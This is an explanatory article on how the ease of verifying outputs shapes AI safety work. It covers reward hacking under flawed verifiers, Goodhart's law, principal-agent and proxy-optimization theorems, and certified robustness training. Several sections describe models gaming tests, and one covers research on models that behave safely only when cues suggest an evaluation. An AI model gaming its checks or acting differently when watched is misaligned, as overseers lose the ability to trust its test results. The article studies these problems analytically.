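# How the ease of checking shapes what AI safety work optimizes

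## What checking is and where it enters AI safety work

AI safety research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. The field depends on tests, and some things are far easier to test than others. A program can quickly confirm that the answer to a sum is right, but no comparable procedure can confirm that a model gives honest advice, or that it would still behave well if it had power over its testers. Researchers and companies therefore tend to train, measure and study what they can check, and this tendency affects the behavior their tests do not cover.

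### Training against a score

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large arrays of numbers ("weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, describes the usual way of setting the weights as trial and error. The system attempts a task, more or less randomly at first. Each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After enough rounds the system performs the task well, but often nobody knows how.

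A *checker* is whatever decides whether an output or a model passes. It may be a suite of software tests, a person who rates answers, a second model that grades them, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule), or a procedure that looks for a mathematical proof that a network has some property. In training, the checker provides the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for instance, a program checks each answer and returns the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

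The *checked region* is the set of inputs, tasks or properties that developers apply a checker to. *Unchecked behavior* is what the model does outside that region. An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains both. The prompt gives a language model six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a rule that turns each digit into a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The checker compares only the last two of the twelve digits with the correct answer. Each of the other ten can be a 1 or a 2, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 well-formed answers earn the full reward, and only one of them is correct.

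### When checking is cheaper than producing

Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but confirming a finished grid only requires checking that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but if its author writes out every step, a computer can confirm that each line follows from the lines before it. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and most of them believe that some problems in this class can't be solved comparably quickly. Because that belief only concerns problems that already have a quick check, it is no reason to expect checking to be easier than producing in general.

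Computer programs are the standard counterexample. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops (the halting problem). Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, and Computer Things, a programming newsletter, concludes that perfect bug finders cannot exist. *Program Verification* (2007), a Grinnell College lecture note, explains that a fully automatic correctness checker would solve the halting problem, because it would have to show that a program stops on every valid input. These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can and do, with effort, produce proofs about particular programs or restricted kinds of input.

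Much of the difficulty of checking comes from claims about every possible input. Running a program on one input can confirm that it fails there, but does little to show that it never fails. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them each second would take more than 580 years. Many safety claims are about every input, because developers want to know that a model will behave well whatever users type, and some users will be looking for inputs that make it misbehave.

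The comparison between producing and checking also depends on what counts as the product. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows in a formal model that finding true statements about programs is harder than checking statements supplied by someone else. So even when a program is easy to write and hard to check, a guarantee about it can be hard to find and easier to check. This suggests that a user could avoid hard-to-check programs by refusing any whose good behavior is not evident and asking for a simpler one or one that comes with a proof. This method works, but it limits the user to programs that are easy to check.

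The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that, for AI systems that write software, producing a complicated candidate solution has become easy and reliably checking it is now harder. The team, which develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, wants a checker to be practical to run at the scale of training, reflect what the user wants, and withstand a model that is getting better at exploiting it. Software tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges cover more of it, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Human experts reflect what the user wants and are hard to exploit, but there are too few of them.

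People also cannot fully state what they want. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of human judgment explicit criteria miss. They used 317 million real judgments on 2.8 million texts, including accepted papers, merged code and stories that readers voted for. They built one predictor from programs alone, another from programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and a third that learned directly from the texts. Programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in peer review, creative writing and humor. Spangher, Huang and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is all tacit knowledge, but a checker built from explicit criteria misses it, even in mathematics and programming.

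### Three choices that ease of checking can decide

One place where checking enters AI safety work is the choice of property to train for. Karnofsky notes that testing a model for toxic language is relatively straightforward. Deception is harder to test for. If developers change the training and then observe fewer deceptive answers, the model may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection, and the count of observed incidents is the same either way. A team that needs to show measurable improvement will have an easier time with toxicity.

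The ease of checking also affects which data or inputs developers train on. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) attributes the scale of training in mathematics and programming to approximate checks that take few resources, such as unit tests (small automatic tests of code), and describes the resources needed for checking as a bottleneck elsewhere. This is one basis for the claim that AI progress follows verifiability. The Qwen Team's pipeline builds training tasks from changes that programmers made to public software projects. It restores each project to its earlier state and accepts the task only if it has tests that fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. There is no obvious way to write such tests for a request to make code pleasant to read.

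Researchers make the remaining choice of which models and problems to study. To study how models exploit flawed checkers, they need to know which outputs were actually good, and outside the laboratory they usually don't. In the digit task, a few lines of code compute the right answer, so the experimenters could separate gains in reward from gains in correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* likewise uses rules that a computer can execute, and its models have 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Karnofsky compares safety research on weak models to medical research that experiments only on lab mice. When he wrote, the available systems could not yet deceive or manipulate people in the ways that worried him. That has partly changed. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports many recent cases of models cheating on tests in ways that look deliberate.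 Small models are still the easiest to analyze, but findings about them may not carry over to large ones.

Each of these choices can create a *selection effect*, a systematic difference between checked and unchecked cases that arises because people chose the cases that were easier to check. For example, programming tasks with good tests probably have clearer instructions than the requests programmers get from customers.

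### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and what nobody measured

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of the one that matters. Rogero lists some common proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. A proxy can be informative until people select for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which answer length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model (a model that predicts which answers people will prefer) could then learn to score length, and selecting for high scores would yield longer answers that are no better.

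Goodhart's law states this problem in general form. In a 1975 paper on monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) examined audits of British universities. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* objects that this cannot be right as stated, and points out that Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. First, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. If the true value and the error are independent and follow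 the same bell curve around zero, an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Second, the old relationship between the score and the goal may not hold at extreme scores. Third, an intervention may raise the proxy without affecting the goal. Fourth, other agents may game the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows formally that the damage varies, with cases that range from a goal that keeps rising with its proxy to a goal that falls to its minimum.

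*Reward hacking* means satisfying the checker without doing the intended task. Rogero's early examples include a boat in a virtual race that circled to collect power-ups and never finished, and a digital claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grasped the ball. A model that writes software can do the same by copying the original repair from the internet, which passes the tests without the model solving the problem itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where the reward rises while performance on the true objective falls.

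Goodhart's law and reward hacking both concern a measure that diverges from its goal. Selection by checkability concerns what nobody measured, and it happens even when every check is correct. Suppose a developer trains a model on arithmetic alone, with a checker that never errs. No amount of optimization will separate a high score from correct arithmetic. But the training also changes weights that the model uses to give legal advice, and the score doesn't show whether that advice got better or worse. The digit task can fit either description, depending on how people use the reward. If they treat it as evidence about the whole answer, it is a poor proxy, and a model that guesses the first ten digits is hacking it. If they treat it as evidence about only the last two digits, the checker is perfect and the other ten digits are unchecked.

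### What can happen to unchecked behavior

When training improves checked behavior, unchecked behavior can get worse, improve too, or remain undetermined. The outcome depends roughly on whether the two compete for the same resources or draw on the same abilities. Schools that teach to a test are an everyday example. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became US law in 2002, required annual testing and penalized schools whose pupils missed their targets. Reading and mathematics counted most.

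*Crowding out* occurs when effort or capacity moves from the unchecked part to the checked part, so that the unchecked part gets worse. In *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013) compared states where the No Child Left Behind Act introduced school accountability with states that already had it. The share of core teaching time spent on mathematics and English rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about 45 minutes a week. Total time did not change detectably, so the minutes came out of science and social studies. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz call these shifts fairly modest. The figures also cover only teaching time, which is an indirect guide to what pupils learned.

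*Spillover* occurs when optimizing the checked part also improves or worsens the unchecked part through something they share. Winters, Greene and Trivitt (2010), in *The Impact of High-Stakes Testing on Student Proficiency in Low-Stakes Subjects*, studied Florida schools that faced sanctions over reading and mathematics. Their pupils made substantial gains in both subjects and in science, where results carried no sanctions. In the University of Arkansas' *Research Finds High-Stakes Testing Doesn't Hurt Other Subjects*, Jay Greene explains that better teacher training and coordination help every subject, and that science requires reading and mathematics. The economist David Figlio approved of the study's general method but told Education Week (2008) that the link to science was "a stretch", since other factors could have produced the gain. Similarly, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz's nationwide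 study, *Under Pressure*, found that schools moved time toward specialist teachers in the tested subjects, with positive or neutral effects on achievement in reading, mathematics and science. A subject can apparently lose teaching time without its results getting worse. Money may be part of the reason, because Dee and colleagues also found that the law raised spending by about $570 per pupil.

Art lessons illustrate the undetermined case. A school can raise its mathematics results while cutting, keeping or expanding art, and the results may look the same whichever it does. What happens to art then depends on something else, such as the principal's preferences. Greene conceded that harm to subjects like art remained plausible and that little research existed. More research would show what happened to art in the schools studied, but mathematics scores would still not be evidence about art in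 other schools.

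## How rewarding the checked part changes the unchecked part

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks for an employer (the principal) who can measure only some of the results. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to drill the skills on the test. In the model, either side can be right, depending on whether more effort on one task makes effort on the other harder or easier.

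### The multitask model in numbers

Suppose a teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort e₂ into creative thinking, which nothing measures. The teacher's cost is

½(e₁² + e₂² + 2γe₁e₂).

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. γ, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how the tasks interact, because the difficulty of an extra unit of e₂ is e₂ + γe₁. If γ is positive, work on basic skills makes creative thinking harder to teach, perhaps because both need the same classroom hours. If γ is negative, work on basic skills makes creative thinking easier to teach, perhaps because pupils who read well are easier to teach. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the economists' terms for these cases, substitutability for positive γ and complementarity for negative γ.

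The teacher also cares about the work without any bonus. Let b be this motivation for each unit of effort on either task, and let a be a bonus for each unit of e₁. The teacher then chooses the efforts that maximize

(b + a)e₁ + be₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂² + 2γe₁e₂).

At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs:

b + a = e₁ + γe₂  
b = e₂ + γe₁

The second equation gives e₂ = b − γe₁. Putting this into the first and solving gives

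e₁ = (b + a − γb) / (1 − γ²)  
e₂ = (b − γ(b + a)) / (1 − γ²)

as long as neither effort comes out negative. With b = 1, a bonus of 1 has these effects:

| Interaction | Checked effort e₁, from a = 0 to a = 1 | Unchecked effort e₂, from a = 0 to a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 → 2 | 0.67 → 0 |
| γ = 0 (independent) | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| γ = −0.5 (complements) | 2 → 3.33 | 2 → 2.67 |

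Each unit of bonus changes e₂ by −γ/(1 − γ²), so a positive γ produces crowding out and a negative γ produces spillover. Checked effort rises in every row. It rises by the same amount, 1.33, for γ = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, although creative thinking disappears in the first case and improves in the second. An inspector who saw only the gain in test scores could not tell these two schools apart.

The teacher's own motivation, b, also matters. If it were zero, a teacher without a bonus would put no effort into teaching creative thinking, so a bonus for basic skills would have no such effort to crowd out. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a modeler can leave out this kind of motivation when there is only one task, but not when there are several.

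They also derive the best bonus, which in this example is B₁ − γB₂ if the test measures e₁ exactly and a unit of effort is worth B₁ to the school on basic skills and B₂ on creative thinking. When both are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5 for the substitutes and 1.5 for the complements. When creative thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills and γ is 0.5, the best bonus is zero, so the school should pay a flat salary even though it has a perfect test of something it values.

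Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker version for tasks that draw on a single pool of attention. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed payment and to divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to focus only on that, so the best contract of the kind the paper considers has no bonus. Another remedy in the paper is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

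### From effort to computation

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) define a model's effort as the finite computation it can spend on a response. They divide the quality of the response into N dimensions, such as accuracy and formatting, of which the checker covers only K. To represent motivation, they treat the model as if it were maximizing a mixture of the reward, with share λ, and the developer's real priorities, with share 1 − λ. A checked dimension with reward rᵢ and real value wᵢ therefore gets the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, while an unchecked one gets only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

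For example, take two dimensions that the developer values equally, with wᵢ = 1, where only the first is checked and carries a reward of 1. With λ = 0.5, their weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the checked dimension gets 80% and the unchecked one 20%. The developer would want 50% each. Wang and Huang prove that whenever some dimensions are unchecked and λ is above zero, the unchecked ones get less effort than in the ideal allocation. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of optimization and that developers cannot simply fix it like a bug.

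This theorem compares unchecked behavior with the ideal, so it leaves open whether training makes that behavior worse than it was before. Spillover and under-investment can occur together. Suppose a model starts with one unit of effort, split evenly between checked and unchecked work, and training triples its effort but shifts the split to 80% checked and 20% unchecked. Unchecked effort rises from 0.5 to 0.6 units, but the ideal would now be 1.5. Similarly, for the teacher with γ = −0.5, a bonus of 1 on basic skills raises e₂ from 2 to 2.67, but the same bonus on both tasks would have raised it to 4.

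Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension. They acknowledge that careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence, so effort on a checked dimension could also improve an unchecked one. They say some under-investment would remain as long as the correlation is imperfect, but they don't prove this.

Wang and Huang also analyze models that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. If each tool adds one dimension of quality and each pair of tools adds another, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 20 tools produce 210. A developer will check an ever smaller share of these dimensions if its spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They infer that reward hacking must then become ever more severe, but this does not follow from their theorem. In their model, a network with no checked dimensions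 has weights proportional to the developer's priorities, and it divides its effort ideally. Adding tools can therefore increase the amount of unchecked behavior without making that behavior worse.

### When a proxy leaves out something of value

Developers can rarely reward everything they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which routinely leave things out because a complete contract would be too costly or impossible to write. On this view, AI researchers should expect rewards to be incomplete and design around the gaps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) examines how much harm the gaps can do as optimization continues.

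"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes the world by L attributes that people value. True utility U and a cost function C both rise with each attribute. Only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

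Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. True utility is then 16. As the system moves resources toward the proxy, true utility rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and true utility falls to about 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1. A designer who tested the system when all four attributes equaled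 5 would find that optimizing the proxy had increased true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If well-being were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the system could not yet have reached the proxy's maximum.

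Ending at the floor may be tolerable, but the paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below a level chosen in advance, however low. The first is compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than that level. This holds, for instance, when costs and benefits add up across attributes, each attribute always has at least some minimum marginal cost, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy has a sufficiently low floor.

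The philosopher Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem does not show whether a given proxy will do harm in practice. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone, and maximizing it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This raises utility from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2), but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3). Compactness holds in both cases. It also fails for every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly do harm in those cases too.

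Neth's Actual Balance condition holds when some attribute the proxy omits starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with the result about floors, this implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds for the world at (3, 3) and fails for the one at (2, 2). For an AI model, the condition could be that the model is already somewhat honest and that no gain in measured performance would make up for losing all of its honesty. That seems plausible for many of the properties safety researchers care about, which makes Actual Balance a more useful condition than compactness. It covers only the eventual outcome, though, not how soon the harm begins.

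### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to the setup remove the guarantee of harm. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that utility is concave (each further increase adds no more benefit than the last) and costs are convex (each further increase costs at least as much as the last).

The most direct change is to stop the system from affecting attributes that the proxy omits, such as diversity and well-being. If those stay the same and the proxy values the attributes it includes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

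Letting people change the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals is not enough by itself. A system can destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone responds, so the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, which yields nothing. Regular intervention works better if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers attributes outside the proxy only to free resources for those in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resources. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, a small efficient improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. People can then update the proxy and repeat the step, provided the system changes the world slowly compared with how often they update.

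In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two have about 0.07, so the proxy includes the right attributes. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. Combining both remedies gives the strongest result. If the designer keeps updating the proxy to cover the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves all others unchanged, the process converges to the best feasible state.

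These guarantees require a lot of measurement. As Neth notes, a designer who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute in every state would hardly need a proxy, and attributes that nobody can measure are hard to hold constant. He considers a more modest rule of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse overall. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult to tell, because harm may appear late or have other causes.

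### Which assumptions fit neural networks

The theorem's assumption of an incomplete proxy fits AI training well, because every reward used in training leaves out something developers care about. Training also improves the reward in small steps, much as the theorem describes. Some resources are clearly scarce too. A response has a limited length, so a sentence that flatters the user leaves less room for a warning. A network has a fixed number of weights, and its developer has a limited training budget.

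The assumption that every attribute uses up resources fits less well, and the result about floors depends on it. The proof works by lowering an attribute the proxy leaves out and using the freed resources to raise the proxy. If understanding instructions helps a network both to write code that passes tests and to follow safety rules, damaging that ability frees nothing useful and may lower the reward. This corresponds to negative γ in the multitask model, and the gains in science at Florida schools that faced sanctions over reading and mathematics may be an example. When abilities share a mechanism, the theorem doesn't show that the unchecked one will fall to its floor.

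Training also usually stops well short of the best possible reward. If a network has spare capacity, it can improve on the checked tasks without giving anything up, and the reward neither encourages nor discourages unmentioned behavior that doesn't affect it. That behavior may still change, because the same weights affect many behaviors. Developers also revise their rewards between training runs, so assuming a fixed proxy is pessimistic. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the paper containing the theorem, recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. A commenter on an Alignment Newsletter issue that covered the paper doubted that maximizing expected utility is a good model of ordinary AI systems.

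The theorem is therefore better read as a description of one possible case than as a forecast. Whether training one behavior helps or harms another depends on the network and its training, so researchers have to measure it. The effect may also change during training. A model might first learn general skills that improve everything and later, once these are exhausted, gain reward only by getting worse at something unchecked. An improvement on a held-out test early in training would therefore not rule out a later decline.

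### Models that agree on every checked case

Suppose a developer tests a network on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, and it gets all one million right. A network that adds correctly everywhere would pass this test, but so would one that adds correctly in this range and answers 7 to everything else. Statisticians call a property *identifiable* if different versions of it would produce different data. The network's behavior on larger numbers is not identifiable from this test, and repeating the test does not help. If the developer could also assume that the network's answer is a linear function of the two numbers, three well-chosen sums would determine all the others.

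*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests. Its theorem assumes that evaluators see a model's behavior in only a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to cues correlated with being tested, and that at least two hypotheses about the model's alignment predict the same behavior throughout the tested set but different behavior elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to that set can distinguish the hypotheses, because they give every possible transcript of the test the same probability, so nothing computed from the transcripts can favor one of them.

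The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem's relevance depends on whether such pairs exist among real networks. Santos-Grueiro gives a simulated example in which an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent is hand-designed to always avoid the lava, and another to take a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

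He also fine-tuned a small language model to switch its behavior when its instructions mentioned an evaluation, and argues from this that a preference for simple solutions does not rule out such models. However, the training data contained examples of both behaviors, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to switch, but not that training on the checked behavior alone would produce the switch. The theorem does not settle that question either. When two models fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on the network's design, its earlier training and the training algorithm. Researchers try to find out which one it produces through experiments on generalization from easy to hard cases.

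Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and deployment. The limit depends on I, the amount of information, in nats, that the model's observations provide about whether it is being tested. The probability of any type of action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, out of a possible 0.69, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the observations reveal nothing, there is no difference, which is one argument for random audits and hidden tests. The limit applies to average behavior, so a model can stay within it and still respond disastrously to a rare request. Santos-Grueiro suggests examining the network's internal computations, which may differ even where outputs agree.

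In the cases so far, the checker was accurate wherever it was applied. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper without experimental results, considers human ratings that are biased on a subset of hard cases, which make up a share α of all cases. There are two possible worlds, and the better answer is the same in both for easy cases but different for hard ones. The paper assumes that ratings of easy cases carry no information. In a hard case, the ratings lean toward one answer by a margin ε, where ε = 0.1 means a 60% to 40% split. Let G be the average loss from acting as if the wrong world were the real one.

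Gaikwad first proves that, after n ratings, any learning method has an expected loss of at least (G/4)·exp(−nακ) in one of the worlds, where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε). With 5% hard cases (α = 0.05) and ε = 0.1, this minimum is about 17% of G after 100 ratings and 0.4% after 1,000. Because the minimum shrinks toward zero as ratings are added, it reflects a shortage of ratings and does not establish a permanent barrier. His second theorem adds an oracle that flags every hard case. With the same numbers, about 230 ratings of hard cases would reduce the expected loss to 1% of G, and the developer would have to look through about 4,600 cases to find them.

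Both calculations require the ratings to lean in opposite directions in the two worlds, and Gaikwad's definitions do not provide this. Suppose answer A is better in one world, where raters choose the better answer 60% of the time, and answer B is better in the other, where they choose the better answer 40% of the time. Raters then choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, so no number of ratings can distinguish the worlds, the loss never shrinks, and flagging the hard cases does not help. The calculations work if raters favor the better answer by the same margin in both worlds, but such ratings are only noisy, not misleading. When the bias is unknown, the developer needs some hard cases whose correct answers come from another source to find out whether raters tend to choose the correct answer or the wrong one.

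## Certified training and networks shaped to be provable

A correct proof never certifies a false claim, whereas human ratings can be biased. In certified training, a checking procedure searches for a proof about the network, and training changes the network so that the search succeeds more often. Researchers have developed the method mostly for image classifiers, which score every possible label and answer with the highest-scoring one. For these networks, the procedure tries to prove that no small change to an image makes the answer wrong.

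### Adversarial examples and the ε-box

Networks that classify ordinary photographs well can fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The alteration can be too faint for people to notice. Researchers usually define "slightly" with a box around the original image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the ε-box contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than ε. Mathematicians call the largest single difference the L∞ norm of the change.

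CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories, describes each photograph with 3,072 numbers. If ε is 8/255, each number can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in either direction. Each photograph then has up to 17³⁰⁷² possible versions, too many to test one by one.

A proof therefore has to cover the whole box at once. Most of these networks consist of layers of ReLU neurons, where ReLU(v) equals v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. If every neuron's input stayed on one side of zero throughout the box, the network would be a linear function there, and its worst point would be easy to find. A neuron is *unstable* if its input can fall on either side of zero within the box. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 50. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training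 Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that the exact problem is NP-hard. A method that solved it quickly for every network would also solve every problem in NP quickly, so such a method probably doesn't exist. Current verifiers divide the problem into cases and use bounds that are quick to compute to rule out many at once, but they often run out of time.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest of these bounds comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each number in the network's calculation with an interval containing every value that number could take. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a software library and benchmark for certified training, illustrate it with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. IBP works through the network one operation at a time:

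x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]  
ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies in [0, 2]  
y lies in 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2]

A few additions prove that y is nonnegative for infinitely many inputs. For a classifier, the proof succeeds if the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

The interval for y happens to be exact, since y is 0 when both inputs are 1 and 2 when both are −1. IBP's intervals always contain every possible value, but they are often too wide. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but when x is between −1 and 1, IBP gives each term the interval [0, 1] and therefore gives the difference the interval [−1, 1]. IBP does not track that both terms depend on the same x, so its bound allows for x being −1 in one term and 1 in the other.

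In a full layer, IBP multiplies the half-width of each incoming interval by the absolute value of the weight and adds up the results, so a negative weight can cancel a value but can't reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the margin between the right label and its only rival is 0.5 + w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x), where w is a positive weight and ReLU(x) varies by 1 over the input interval. The true margin is always 0.5, so the classifier is safe for any w. But IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − w, so the proof fails once w reaches 0.5. Training on the bound therefore pushes w toward zero, even though the classifier is already safe.

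Nothing is lost in that example, because the two terms contributed nothing to the output. But useful calculations rely on cancellation too. For example, the larger of two numbers x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both lie between 0 and 1, the result is at most 1, but IBP's upper bound is 2. More precise methods, called convex relaxations, enclose each ReLU in a simple region and keep some of the links between neurons. The tightest relaxation that handles neurons one at a time lowers the bound to 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers in a form that makes this relaxation exact on every box (a range for each input), so rewriting the network can't close the gap in general.

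This result concerns only exact bounds, so it doesn't limit what provable networks can do in general. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it with IBP bounds as close to exact as desired. So in principle, IBP can certify an accurate and robust classifier if one exists, but the network might have to be very large, and training might not find it.

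### Training on the bound

The ordinary training loss for a classifier depends on its margins. If mᵢ is the right label's score minus the score of label i, the loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

with the sum running over the wrong labels. The *verified loss* uses the same formula but puts IBP's lower bound in place of each mᵢ. In the example above, with w = 1, the true margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, while the bound of −0.5 gives 0.97. The training algorithm responds to the larger number.

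Adversarial training uses an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves through the box in small steps that increase the loss, and trains the network on the image the attack reaches. The box may contain a worse image, so the loss at this point is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas the verified loss is an upper bound. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that they do.

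Most recent methods combine the two. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging image and applies IBP only to a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average,

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × verified loss.

Mao and colleagues obtained their best certified results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 with α = 0.5 for MTL-IBP and a box 70% of the full width for SABR. At 2/255, they used α = 0.01 and a box 10% of the full width. A low value of either mixed loss no longer implies a proof, because neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case. The certificates are still valid because researchers run a separate verifier over the full box after training.

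Other methods shape the network even more directly. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for the difference between what a relaxation predicts in its worst case and what the network computes for the same altered image. This penalty rewards the network only for being easy to bound accurately, not for recognizing objects. Adding it raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

### The paradox of certified training

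Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with tighter relaxations did not consistently do better than training with IBP across four datasets, even if loose bounds penalize safe networks. They compared five relaxations on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3. Training with IBP gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%. Training with CROWN gave only 70.2%, although CROWN certifies far more images than IBP when applied to an ordinary network.

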